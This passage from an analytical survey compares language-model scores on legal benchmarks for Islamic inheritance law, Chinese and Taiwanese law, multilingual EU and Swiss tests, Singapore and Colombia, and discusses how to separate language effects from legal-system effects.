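| Llama 4 Scout | 31.3% | 39.5% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 24.3% | 34.2% | 18.2% |
| ALLaM-2 7B | 15.3% | 7.9% | 13.6% |

Five of the six models scored higher on the Family Code than on the whole benchmark. But the Family Code has only 38 questions, so the margin of error on Gemini 2.0 Flash's score is about 16 points, which is too wide to conclude that the Family Code is easy.

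All six models were less accurate in the "Family Law" category than overall. But on the F1-like measure with α = 1, which gives partial credit, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73.5 in family law and 64.8 overall. It found many of the correct options without matching the whole set, which could happen if these questions have more correct options than usual. The scores don't show that the Islamic origins of family law make it harder for models.

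Gemini 2.0 Flash did best on contracts, at 64.9 percent, and the constitution, at 58.6 percent. The researchers suggest this is because these fields use concepts shared with other countries. That is plausible, but the benchmark has only 37 questions on contracts and 70 on the constitution.

### Dividing an estate

Islamic inheritance law gives certain relatives fixed fractions of an estate, so most cases have an exact answer that a program can check. Suppose a man dies, survived by his wife, father, mother, four daughters and a brother, and 270,000 riyals remain after debts and bequests.

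1. List the relatives and remove anyone whom a closer relative excludes. The father excludes the brother.
2. Assign the fixed shares. Because the man had children, his wife gets 1/8 and each parent gets 1/6. The daughters, who have no brother, share 2/3.
3. Add the shares over a common denominator: 3/24 + 4/24 + 4/24 + 16/24 = 27/24. The shares exceed the estate.
4. Reduce all the shares in proportion by changing the denominator to 27. The wife gets 3/27, or 30,000 riyals, instead of the 33,750 that 1/8 would have given her.
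5. Divide the daughters' 16/27 equally. Each gets 4/27, or 40,000 riyals.

Sometimes the fixed shares leave a surplus. If a man's only heirs are his wife and a full sister, the wife gets 1/4 and the sister gets 1/2. The remaining quarter also goes to the sister, because a spouse has no claim to the surplus.

Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning*, tested seven models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about inheritance. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions from religious rulings on the website IslamWeb, and four experts reviewed them. Each question has six options, so guessing would score about 17 percent.

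| Model | Beginner questions | Advanced questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94.4% | 92.4% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 89.6% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | 86.8% | 61.2% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57.8% | 39.8% | 48.8% |
| Fanar | 60.4% | 35.8% | 48.1% |
| Mistral Saba 24B | 58.6% | 30.4% | 44.5% |
| ALLaM 7B | 58.0% | 27.8% | 42.9% |

o3 and Gemini 2.5 work through a problem before answering, which suits a calculation with several dependent steps. Gemini may also have had an advantage because a model from the same family wrote the questions, but that can't explain o3's higher score. AlDahoul (2025), in *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases*, had o3 and two Gemini 2.5 models vote on questions from the same competition. They reached up to 92.7 percent, which is no better than o3's score alone in the other study, though the two may not have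 used the same questions.

ALLaM, from Saudi Arabia, and Fanar, from Qatar, were developed for Arabic. Their low scores are weak evidence against Arabic-focused models in general, because the researchers could test only small versions with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Models can also choose the right multiple-choice answer but reason badly. Experts read the explanations behind 40 correct answers and found basic errors in 27.5 percent of ALLaM's, 32.5 percent of Fanar's and 47 percent of Llama's. One of Llama's explanations cited a saying of the Prophet that doesn't exist. According to *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning*, Gemini's explanations were consistently sound.

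*MAWARITH* (Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues, 2026) removed the answer options. Models have to name the heirs and the excluded relatives, give the initial shares, indicate whether these need adjusting, and calculate the final shares. Heirs, initial shares and final shares each count for 30 percent of the score, and the type of adjustment for 10 percent.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 out of 1 on 500 test cases, while the open-weight and Arabic-focused models scored between 0.33 and 0.44. Gemini completed the first step, identifying the heirs and exclusions, without error in 78 percent of cases, and no other model did so in more than 25 percent. Llama 3.3 sometimes gave shares to brothers and uncles even though the dead person had a son, which bars them from inheriting.

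A larger version of Fanar, with 27 billion parameters, came last at 0.33. Qwen3-32B, a multilingual model of similar size, scored 0.44, so size alone doesn't explain Fanar's weakness on inheritance.

The scoring is lenient on initial shares, which count as correct if they are within 0.1 of the right fraction. A model could answer 1/8 instead of 1/6 and lose no credit at that step. However, the limit of 4,096 tokens may have lowered some models' scores by cutting off long calculations.

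Bouchekif and colleagues took the correct answers from an ordinary online inheritance calculator. A chatbot could use such a calculator too and would then only have to identify the relatives correctly.

An answer that is correct under the classical rules can be wrong in a particular country. If a man leaves one living son and the children of another son who died before him, the living son excludes the grandchildren under the classical rules, but Morocco's 2004 Family Code gives them an obligatory bequest of up to a third of the estate.

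The answer can also depend on the school of law. One question in the 2025 test required the Maliki rule on an intersex heir's share, but Gemini's justification used the Shafi'i rule.

### Classical texts from seven schools

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tests these differences between schools with 718 questions drawn from 38 legal works written over 1,200 years. The sample questions printed in the paper are in English with some Arabic terms, so the benchmark is better evidence of what models know about Islamic law than of how well they handle legal Arabic. It doesn't test the current law of any one country.

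o3 graded answers from nine models. GPT-5 scored highest, with 67.7 percent, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 65.6. Llama 3.1 8B came last with 31.0.

The overall score is the plain average of 13 task scores, so a task with five questions counts as much as one with 267. Two more correct answers on the five-question task would raise a model's overall score by 3.1 points, more than GPT-5's lead over Claude.

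The 267-question task asks whether a given book discusses a given concept. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97.8 percent and GPT-5 93.6 percent, probably because the answer is nearly always yes.

GPT-5 explained the reason behind a rule correctly 78 percent of the time but listed a rule's conditions correctly only 47 percent of the time. Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that models can reason from general principles but lack knowledge of the exact texts. Another possibility is that graders accept a general explanation more readily than a list with a fixed number of items.

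Some questions contain a deliberate error. Abu Hanifa, after whom the Hanafi school is named, held that a contract for advance payment and later delivery must state six things. One question asks for all eight, and Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. On 51 such questions, with solved examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 challenged the error in 92 percent of cases, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted it in 86 percent.

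The IslamicLegalBench paper calls its benchmark the first to cover several schools of Islamic law across a broad range of subjects. An earlier test, FiqhQA, covers four schools but only their rules on worship, so the claim to be first depends on the range of subjects. On FiqhQA, GPT-4o answered 56 percent of the questions correctly for the Hanafi school and 37 percent for the Maliki school, which Morocco follows.

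## Chinese benchmarks and what models scored on them

Mainland China has plenty of legal text for models to learn from, and its law is based on codes rather than American or English precedent. This makes it a good place to test whether models do badly on foreign law because they have seen too little of it. In 2023, the best model on a broad test of Chinese law was American and answered only about half of the examination questions correctly. By April 2026, several Chinese models scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on a similar test.

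### Where the questions and the models came from

The first large set of questions came from the national judicial examination, which people in China must pass to become lawyers or judges. *JEC-QA* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) turned the exam into a dataset. It has 26,365 multiple-choice questions, some of them from related websites, according to the survey *Natural Language Processing for the Legal Domain* (2024).

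Much of the rest came from published judgments. CAIL, a Chinese competition on AI and law, turned them into tasks such as predicting the charge or the prison term from the facts of a case. Nine of the 20 tasks in LawBench (Fei, Shen and colleagues, 2023) come from CAIL. To train a legal model, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gathered 86.4 million judgments in *PoliLegalLM*, nearly as many as the 99.5 million decisions in Ukraine's register.

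China also has laboratories that build models worth comparing. In 2023, LawBench already tested 22 models made mainly for the Chinese language and nine law-tuned models, which have extra training on legal text.

Three of the later benchmarks reuse questions from JEC-QA, so good scores on all three are not independent evidence of a model's ability. A model that has memorised JEC-QA will score higher on each of them.

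### Examination questions since 2019

JEC-QA separates questions about legal concepts from questions that require analysing a case. The best models of 2019 answered about 28 percent correctly, compared with 81 percent for skilled people and 64 percent for unskilled people. *How Does NLP Benefit Legal System* (2020) attributes the gap partly to questions that require several steps of reasoning. For example, whether a tenant objected in time may depend first on when the notice arrived and then on which version of the law applied.

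LawBench reused 500 questions of each kind and kept only those with one correct option out of four. *Pub-LawBench* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also used both kinds.

| Benchmark | Model | Concept questions | Case questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench, 2023 | GPT-4 | 55.2% | 48.6% |
| LawBench, 2023 | InternLM-Chat 7B (Chinese) | 40.4% | 34.2% |
| LawBench, 2023 | ChatGPT | 36.0% | 27.4% |
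| LawBench, 2023 | ChatLaw-13B (law-tuned) | 28.4% | 28.8% |
| LawBench, 2023 | Fuzi-Mingcha 6B (law-tuned) | 7.8% | 7.0% |
| Pub-LawBench, 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 (Chinese) | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Pub-LawBench, 2026 | Gemini 3 | 71.0% | 76.9% |
| Pub-LawBench, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.5% | 53.5% |
| Pub-LawBench, 2026 | Qwen3-Max (Chinese) | 55.0% | 42.7% |
| Pub-LawBench, 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 54.0% | 56.0% |

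The later test was probably harder or more strictly marked. GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, scored 44.0 and 38.5 percent on it, 10 to 11 points below GPT-4's scores in LawBench. Progress since 2023 may therefore be larger than the table suggests. But the questions have been public for years, and some models may have memorised them.

### Three kinds of model on LawBench

LawBench divides its tasks into three levels:

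- Memorization (two tasks): reciting an article from its number and answering the concept questions.
- Understanding (ten tasks): for example, finding the point on which two parties disagree.
- Application (eight tasks): for example, predicting a charge, adding up the money involved in a crime or answering a client's question.

GPT-4 had the highest average score of the 51 models, at 52.35, followed by ChatGPT at 42.15. The two best models built mainly for Chinese, Qwen-Chat and InternLM-Chat, averaged 37.00 and 35.73. The best law-tuned models, Fuzi-Mingcha and ChatLaw-13B, averaged about 33.

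GPT-4's average of 52 combines tasks with different scoring rules, so it isn't the percentage of questions answered correctly. GPT-4 scored 82.6 on predicting prison terms, where a close answer earns most of the credit, and 19.7 on answering clients' questions, where the score depends on how much wording a reply shares with the reference answer.

Among models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, those built for Chinese clearly beat the multilingual ones. Legal training also helped in the three cases where Fei and colleagues compared a law-tuned model with its base model. But the developers had started from weak base models, and the legal training didn't make up for that.

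Fuzi-Mingcha's average is also suspect. It scored 97.6 on reading comprehension, where no other model reached 65, and the researchers suspect contamination. Without that task, its average drops to 29.7, below ChatLaw-13B's 32.4. Its examination scores are far below chance, probably because many of its replies didn't fit the expected format. The scoring program gives no credit for a reply in which it finds no option, or more than one.

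Two LawBench tasks tested whether having the text of the law helps models predict prison terms. The first gave only the number of the governing article, and the second gave its full text. GPT-4 scored 82.6 on the first and 81.9 on the second, and most of the models compared did no better with the text. *TW-LegalBench* nevertheless cites LawBench as evidence that models generally do better when they have the statute.

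### Questions written by legal experts

*LexEval* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2024) relies less on existing datasets. It has 14,150 questions across 23 tasks. Eleven tasks reuse older material, two come from the national examination, and legal experts wrote the other ten. All 18 experts had passed that examination, and they earned $0.70 for each approved question, close to the cost per item of Vietnam's VLegal-Bench. The benchmark tests memorization, understanding, logical inference, discrimination (such as recognising similar cases), writing and ethics.

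GPT-4 again came first among 38 models, with an average of 52.4, but Qwen-14B-Chat, a much smaller Chinese model, was close behind with 48.6. The best law-tuned model averaged only 30.2. Qwen was far better than GPT-4 at choosing the article that applies to the facts of a criminal case, scoring 91.0 percent to GPT-4's 68.3. GPT-4 was better at legal calculations, with 66.0 percent to Qwen's 44.7. One would expect this if Chinese training mainly adds knowledge of Chinese law and a stronger general model reasons better.

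Every model did badly on questions about how the law has changed. GPT-4 scored 14.0 percent, and none of the 15 leading models reached 20 percent.

On concept questions drawn from JEC-QA, GPT-4 scored 34.0 percent in LexEval and 55.2 percent in LawBench. One possible reason is that LexEval kept questions with several correct options, which LawBench left out. JEC-QA scores are therefore hard to interpret unless readers know how the questions were selected.

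### The same tests in April 2026

Huang and colleagues ran LawBench and LexEval on newer models and on their own law-tuned model, PoliLegalLM-30B. The table compares three of their LexEval results with GPT-4's from 2024. Each score is the average across the tasks at that level.

| LexEval level | GPT-4 (2024 test) | GPT-5 (2026 test) | Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro (2026 test) | PoliLegalLM-30B (2026 test) |
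|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 27.8 | 60.2 | 74.9 | 60.4 |
| Understanding | 79.8 | 84.3 | 88.5 | 82.8 |
| Logical inference | 59.9 | 74.5 | 81.6 | 76.4 |
| Discrimination | 37.5 | 40.7 | 30.1 | 38.2 |
| Writing | 23.2 | 20.6 | 20.2 | 27.1 |
| Ethics | 65.4 | 69.7 | 73.0 | 63.7 |
| All 23 tasks | 52.4 | 61.8 | 66.0 | 62.2 |

The biggest change is in memorization, the level where GPT-4 was weakest apart from writing. Doubao, a Chinese general-purpose model, scored highest there. Two other Chinese models, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-5, also beat GPT-5 overall, with about 65 points each. But GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 before the report came out, so this is not a comparison of each country's best models.

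The writing scores have hardly changed. They measure how much wording an answer shares with a reference text, so any gain by PoliLegalLM may come from learning how Chinese legal documents are usually phrased. The two discrimination tasks have fixed answers, so their flat scores are stronger evidence of a lack of progress.

Scores have risen much less on LawBench. GPT-5 averaged 59.2, seven points more than GPT-4 in 2023. Qwen3.5-397B averaged 51.0, below GPT-4 and almost nine points below the older and smaller Qwen3-235B. On LexEval, however, it beat Qwen3-235B by five points. Similarly, Doubao's cheaper "mini" version beat the Pro version by 24 points on LawBench's memorization tasks but trailed it by ten on LexEval's. These reversals suggest that LawBench scores now depend partly on whether a model's answers fit scoring rules written for 2023 models.

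Huang and colleagues also found that some reference answers in LawBench's article-recitation task had always been wrong, while others were right in 2023 but had since gone out of date. They removed the questions with clearly wrong answers and told the models to apply the law as of September 2023.

PoliLegalLM, a version of Qwen3-30B with added legal training, averaged 61.0 on LawBench, the highest score in the report. Qwen3-30B itself averaged 54.0, and ChatLaw-33B, a law-tuned model from 2023, scored 26.1. Nearly all of PoliLegalLM's gain over Qwen3-30B came from training on worked legal tasks. These included predicting charges and sentences, which both public benchmarks also test, and Huang and colleagues describe no check for overlap between the training data and the test questions.

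The PoliLegalLM team's own test, PoliLegal, has 2,000 multiple-choice questions based on records such as government hotline calls and police reports. PoliLegalLM scored 87.4 percent, and GLM-5, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 86.5 percent. The 0.9-point lead is within the margin of error of about 1.5 points, and PoliLegalLM had trained on the same kinds of records, so the result is weak evidence that a legal office needs a specialized legal model.

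### Comparing models with legal professionals

LawBench and LexEval have no human baseline. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) had six legal professionals answer questions from *LexGenius*, their new benchmark of 8,385 items. To reduce contamination, the team used recent examination questions and court cases. A language model rewrote some of the examination questions and generated others, and nine master's students in law reviewed them.

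The professionals averaged 87.8 percent, while DeepSeek-R1, the best of 12 models, averaged 64.5 percent. This 23-point gap may not hold for current models, because all 12 date from 2025 or earlier and the two from OpenAI, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, were small.

The gap between models and professionals also varied by type of question. On questions that require combining rules from different fields of law, DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.9 percent and the professionals scored 88.9. On questions about how court procedure differs between jurisdictions, DeepSeek-V3 scored 81.2 percent, slightly more than the professionals' 79.3. Liu and colleagues report no options-only test.

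LexGenius also reports attempts to improve four small Qwen models. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 27.9 to 56.8 percent after training on other LexGenius questions. The same model had scored 55.9 percent in the main test without this training, so the gain may only have made up for a fault in how the second test was set up. Retrieval lowered the scores of two of the four models, but it searched a collection made from other LexGenius questions, so this result isn't evidence that retrieving statutes does harm.

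### Answers meant for the public

To explain why they built Pub-LawBench, Zheng and colleagues give the example of a tenant whose heater has been broken for weeks and who asks a chatbot whether to stop paying rent. A lawyer might want to hear that the defect is a material breach of the landlord's duty, but the tenant needs to know what to do next, such as sending a written notice with a deadline.

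The benchmark has nine question-answering tasks and four writing tasks, such as drafting a defence. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest average of 17 models, at 71.8, followed by Gemini 3 with 70.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 69.0. Four law-tuned models averaged between 36 and 45, about the same as general-purpose models of similar size. The best of the four, SaulLM-7B, was trained only on English.

SaulLM could do that because four of the nine question-answering tasks are in English. In one of them, CaseHOLD, the model picks the summary of an American ruling, so the overall average is not a score on Chinese law.

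DeepSeek-V3's first place also depends on two open-answer tasks, which the benchmark scores by how close each answer is in meaning to a reference answer. On one of them, six of the nine commercial models scored about 83, while Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 all scored about 29. The same three were also far behind on the other task. A split this clean looks more like a difference in how the researchers collected or processed the replies than in legal skill. Without the two tasks, Gemini 3 would lead DeepSeek-V3 by 75.0 to 69.7.

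The benchmark probably does not measure usefulness to the public. Most of its question-answering tasks come from professional or examination datasets. The prompt asks for a "professional legal language style", and replies score higher on one measure if they contain many different legal terms. An answer might therefore lose points for being easy for a tenant to follow.

A separate measure, which counts how many of the reference answer's key points a reply contains, ranks the models differently. Gemini 3 averaged 85.3 percent and the small Qwen2.5-7B averaged 81.8 percent, both well ahead of DeepSeek-V3 at 64.9 percent.

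Zheng and colleagues also describe an error that a layperson would probably miss. In a dispute over construction waste blocking access, Gemini 3 relied on China's Property Law, which the Civil Code replaced in 2021. Whether this was wrong depends on the date of the dispute.

### What carries over to Taiwan

Taiwan shares a written language with the mainland but uses Traditional rather than Simplified characters and has its own laws. *TW-LegalBench* tested 13 models on 16,493 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's official examinations of 2020 to 2024, 117 essay questions, and 535 criminal cases sampled from a collection of 14,325 judgments. The table shows nine of the models.

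| Model | Multiple choice | Essay marking points fully met, of 580 | Prison term within three months | Citations that match the court's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.0% | 160 | 50.3% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 76.7% | 166 | 40.4% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B (mainland) | 69.1% | 115 | 21.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 52 | 16.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama-Taiwan 70B | 63.4% | 55 | not reported | not reported |
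| Llama 3.1 405B | 60.5% | 21 | 18.1% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (mainland) | 49.7% | 17 | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| Llama-Taiwan 8B | 44.9% | 5 | 56.8% | 9.9% |
| Breeze 7B (Taiwan) | 39.6% | 10 | 31.9% | 2.6% |

General skill in Chinese seems to help. Qwen2.5-7B beat Breeze, a model of the same size trained on Traditional Chinese, by ten points on the multiple-choice questions, though Qwen is also about six months newer. But Qwen3-235B, despite its strength in mainland Chinese, did not beat the best American models. Local training also helped. Llama-Taiwan 70B beat the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

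GPT-4o's average score stayed about the same when Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the 2024 questions into Simplified Chinese and English, but its scores in particular fields changed. In English, it did better on the law requiring officials to declare their property, which draws on American legislation, and worse on questions about Taiwan's own numerical limits, such as those in its tax codes. The Simplified version also replaced some formal terms with everyday ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the script.

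What doesn't carry over is local detail. The 290 questions that every model got wrong involve 149 different statutes, including the act that governs the National Palace Museum. One of them is about inheritance. A widowed parent gives one son NT$1.5 million to study abroad and the other NT$1.5 million to open a shop, then dies leaving NT$3 million. Under article 1173 of Taiwan's Civil Code, the money for the shop counts as an advance on the inheritance, but the money for studying does not. The calculation is therefore:

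1. Add the shop money back to the estate: 3 + 1.5 = NT$4.5 million.
2. Divide by two: each son's share is NT$2.25 million.
3. Subtract the advance from the shopkeeper's share, which leaves him NT$0.75 million. The student receives the full NT$2.25 million.

Eleven of the 13 models gave the student NT$1.5 million, as if the law treated the two gifts alike.

### Harder tasks

Taiwan's essay examinations give a human baseline for long answers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the models' essays using the official marking points. Five models scored high enough to pass the bar examination, but none scored high enough to pass the examination for judges and prosecutors. On that examination, which is marked out of 800, the top 3 percent of candidates scored more than 100 points above the best model. The comparison is rough because human examiners marked the candidates' essays, and no one checked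 how the two grading models would have marked them.

Qwen3-235B had the highest total in both examinations, even though GPT-5 fully met 166 marking points to Qwen's 115. Partial credit, differences in subject weights and the exclusion of 2020 from the human comparison could explain this mismatch, but Qwen's higher totals are not strong evidence that it writes better answers on Taiwanese law.

Essays also show differences between models that multiple-choice scores don't. Qwen3-235B scored less than three points higher than GPT-4o on the multiple-choice questions, but its essays fully met more than twice as many marking points.

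The criminal cases required models to list the provisions that the court applied. The best model, Llama-Taiwan 8B, matched the court in only 9.9 percent of its citations. Of Claude Sonnet 4.5's citations, 24.1 percent were to provisions that don't exist. The comparison includes paragraphs and subparagraphs as well as article numbers, so some citations to the right article may have counted as wrong.

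Llama-Taiwan 8B also came closest on prison terms, though its essays met only five of the 580 marking points. The researchers think its training data included many court judgments and that it reproduces sentencing patterns rather than reasoning from the law. Training on local text can therefore raise a model's score on one task without improving its legal advice.

Models still do worse than legal professionals on Chinese law, but ample text and strong local models have helped enough that much of the gap is now on harder tasks. Models recall far more Chinese law than they did in 2023, and Chinese developers no longer depend on American models for that. Most of the remaining weak results are on combining rules from several fields, writing full answers and citing the exact provision. Some of those results come from models more than a year old, so the gap may have narrowed since. The results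 also don't show that Chinese law is harder for models than American law, because these benchmarks, unlike CrossLex, don't include matched questions on both.

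## Separating the effect of language from the effect of the legal system

Suppose a model answers 82 percent of the questions on an American legal benchmark correctly but only 60 percent of those on Norland's. The gap has at least three possible causes: the model may read Norland's language badly, know less about its law, or face harder questions.

The right fix for a low score depends on its cause. Translating a tenant's question into English could help a model that processes the original language poorly, and putting section 12 in the prompt could help one that lacks information about the law. If the score is low only because the questions are harder, the model may be as accurate on Norland's law as on equally hard questions about American law.

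### A two-by-two comparison

The Norland team can separate these causes by asking both sets of questions in both languages. The figures below are invented for illustration and assume 200 questions on each country's law, each naming the country.

| | Norland law | US law |
|---|---|---|
| Asked in Norland's language | 60% | 74% |
| Asked in English | 66% | 82% |

Each column has the same questions in two languages. Asking in English raises the score by 6 points on Norland law and 8 points on US law. The bottom row uses one language for both legal systems, and the model scores 16 points lower on Norland law than on US law. It may know less about Norland law, or the questions may be harder, but the four scores aren't enough to tell which.

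Human baselines can help. Suppose newly qualified Norland lawyers score 70 percent on the Norland questions, and newly qualified American lawyers score 85 percent on the American ones, each group in its own language. The 22-point gap between the model's original scores then divides as follows:

| Part of the gap | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 66 − 60 | 6 |
| Harder questions | 85 − 70 | 15 |
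| Less knowledge of Norland law | (82 − 66) − 15 | 1 |

Without the lawyers' scores, the team might have concluded that the model knew much less about Norland law.

The calculation works only if the two groups of lawyers are similarly well prepared and take the test under the same conditions. It also assumes that questions that are harder for people are harder for models to the same degree. Translation errors can make the effect of language look larger or smaller. Because the two legal systems require different questions, the 16-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The 1 point attributed to knowledge could therefore easily be zero or several points higher.

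Published tests usually fill only one or two of the four cells.

### One law in several languages

*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) uses official translations of EU laws and judgments to test older models from Google and Meta on the same law in different languages. The legal tasks cover nine official EU languages. The study tests six others, including Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, only on general reading and reasoning.

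In one task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, wrote key phrases for judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, and another Gemini model rated them from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.79 for Maltese, 3.77 for English, 3.50 for French and 3.32 for Greek. French has far more digital text than Maltese, so the amount of text can't explain this order, although the second model may have given higher ratings in some languages than in others for equally good phrases.

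In another task, the same model labeled EU laws with topics from a list of 567. Its F1 score was between 0.18 and 0.21 in all six languages tested. A team that had tested only Bulgarian, where the model scored 0.18, might have attributed the low score to the language, when it was mainly due to the difficulty of the task.

The wording of the instructions can also change which language a model scores higher in. Ioannou and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash whether clauses in websites' terms of service were fair to consumers. With a basic instruction, it judged 52 percent of the Polish clauses and 44 percent of the English ones correctly. When they told it not to hesitate to choose a strong label, it scored 65 percent in Polish and 66 percent in English.

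Ioannou and colleagues also report that Gemini did better in languages whose grammar is closer to that of English. This is weak evidence about law because the overall scores combine legal and general tasks. The method also scales the scores on each task so that the best language gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If a task covers only English and German, and German scores lower, German gets 0 whether the gap is one point or thirty.

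That task was *LEXam*, a set of questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. Ioannou and colleagues tested two Gemini models on 500 multiple-choice and 400 written questions in each language.

| Model | Multiple choice, English | Multiple choice, German | Written answers, English | Written answers, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 40% | 3.71 out of 5 | 2.77 out of 5 |
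| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 51% | 4.14 out of 5 | 3.62 out of 5 |

The newer model's 23-point gap on multiple choice is much too large to be chance, but it isn't necessarily an effect of language. The English and German questions come from different exams, which LEXam left untranslated because translation might have changed their legal meaning. If the English exams deal more with international law and the German ones with Swiss law, the gap also reflects what the models know about each. Students' marks could show whether the German exams were harder, but the dataset doesn't include the marks because of university restrictions.

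Ioannou and colleagues found better evidence of a language effect in another experiment, where they inserted random characters into the questions to imitate typing errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash's multiple-choice score stayed the same in English and fell by 4 points in German. Its score for written answers fell by 0.12 in English and 0.43 in German. Because each change is measured against the model's original score in the same language, the difference between the exams matters less, though errors may lower scores more on questions that were already hard.

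The court decisions in *One Law, Many Languages* are different cases in each language, because Swiss courts usually write each judgment in only one language. Comparing scores on them across languages therefore doesn't isolate the effect of language, even though Swiss federal statutes exist in German, French and Italian. BhashaBench V1 has questions on Indian law in Hindi and English, but a gap between the scores in the two languages would measure the effect of language only if the two sets of questions matched. The same is true of the bilingual Bangladeshi benchmark.

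The language of the instructions can affect a model's score even when the legal text stays the same. Ovcharov asked two models to predict the outcomes of Ukrainian court cases, with instructions in either Ukrainian or English. English instructions lowered Nova Pro's macro-F1 by 5.3 points and raised Nemotron Super 3's by 5.8. Rewording the Ukrainian instructions changed the scores by only 0.7 and 2.1 points. Writing all of a benchmark's instructions in English may therefore favour some models over others.

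The clearest evidence that language alone can lower scores comes from outside law. Da Silva and Eicher's comprehension test changed only the language of the passage. The average score on the harder questions was 0.456 in English and 0.395 in Portuguese, a 13 percent drop, even though Portuguese is a well-resourced language. This is a reason to expect some language effect in legal tests, though its size may differ.

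### One language, another country's law

Singapore's law is in English, so low scores on questions about it are unlikely to come from poor reading of the language. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) describes SG-LegalClarify, a test that Scale AI and a Singapore government agency released in November 2026. Singapore's legal system builds on English common law but has its own statutes, so a model can know the general principles and still give the wrong rule.

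Legal professionals wrote 1,100 questions. They deliberately left out facts needed for the answer in 760 of them and paired each of these with a complete version, for a total of 1,860 scenarios. In one, a driver asks about the penalty for speeding on an expressway, which depends on the type of vehicle, its speed and the driver's existing demerit points. Models can ask a simulated user for the missing facts.

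Three model judges marked 19 models' answers against criteria written by experts. The best model met 69.8 percent of the mandatory criteria without web search and 77.8 percent with it. The average across models was 53.8 percent without search and 63.0 percent with it. Even with search, models met only 56.5 percent of the criteria for stating the right rule.

The gain from searching suggests that the models scored low partly because they lacked knowledge of Singapore law. But search might also raise scores on American law, and there is no matching American test to check this. There is also no score from Singapore lawyers to show how demanding the criteria are. The gap between the best model's 69.8 percent and the 89 percent that leading models reach on LegalBench therefore can't be used to estimate how much less they know about Singapore law.

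Some of the lost marks had little to do with knowledge of the law. Without search, models asked no question in about 39 percent of the scenarios with missing facts. But even in trials with search where a model asked about every missing fact, it reached the correct conclusion only 55.6 percent of the time.

The Colombian benchmark covers the law of a civil-law country in Spanish, another well-resourced language. Manrique and colleagues put 1,042 questions to 15 models in a closed-book test. On the 305 multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.5 percent, Claude Opus 4.5 86.9 percent and GPT-5.4 85.9 percent. Command R, a 2024 model, came last with 57.7 percent.

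Models did much worse on written answers, and none scored above 0.451 out of 1 for correctness. Three quarters of this score depends on how well the claims in an answer match those in an expert's reference answer, and the rest on how similar the two answers are in overall meaning. A score of 0.451 therefore doesn't mean that 45 percent of the answers were right, though the paper sometimes treats it roughly that way. A legal team judged 41.8 percent of a sample of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, while a model grading the same sample judged 8.8 percent useful.

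Poor Spanish is unlikely to be the main cause of the errors. The models nearly always answered the question they were asked, which would be difficult if they had misunderstood it. Many errors were about exact details of Colombian law. Of the ten hardest written questions, three were about which judge wrote a particular ruling and four were about article numbers in a 2022 law on conciliation. The researchers also checked 5,140 citations to legal provisions in a sample of the models' answers. Overall, 53.2 percent were correct and 45.2 percent pointed to a real provision that didn't support the claim. GPT-5.4 got 90.3 percent of its citations right.

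Many Colombian lawyers would struggle to recall an article number from memory, and some questions were hard for reasons unrelated to legal knowledge. Among the ten multiple-choice questions that models most often got wrong, two depended on an official resolution that the prompt didn't include. One had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". The researchers classed others as ambiguous or as involving disputed doctrine. Giving Colombian lawyers the same closed-book test would show how much of the models' difficulty comes from the questions.

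An earlier study by some of the same researchers used 458 examination questions in Spanish from Bolivia, Colombia and Puerto Rico. The best of five models answered 79.7 percent correctly. This score combines the three countries, so it can hide a large difference between them. Even separate scores would not isolate the effect of the legal system, because each country's examiners wrote their own questions.

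### The same facts under three countries' laws

*CrossLex* avoids part of this problem by applying the laws of China, California and Germany to the same facts. It covers 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. Its 6,149 questions are based on seven sets of facts for each issue.

In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract's validity may depend on whether a guardian ratifies it. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it. In Germany, the contract may need a parent's consent beforehand or approval afterwards.

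CrossLex has three formats:

- One country: the question names a country, and the model picks the right conclusion under its law.
- Whole set: each option gives a conclusion for all three countries, and the model picks the option in which all three are right.
- Matching: the model gets a pool of conclusions and assigns one to each country.

The table shows accuracy for six of the 17 models. The last four columns all concern the matching format.

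| Model | One country | Whole set | China matched | California matched | Germany matched | All three matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 91.8% | 95.3% | 95.5% | 86.9% |
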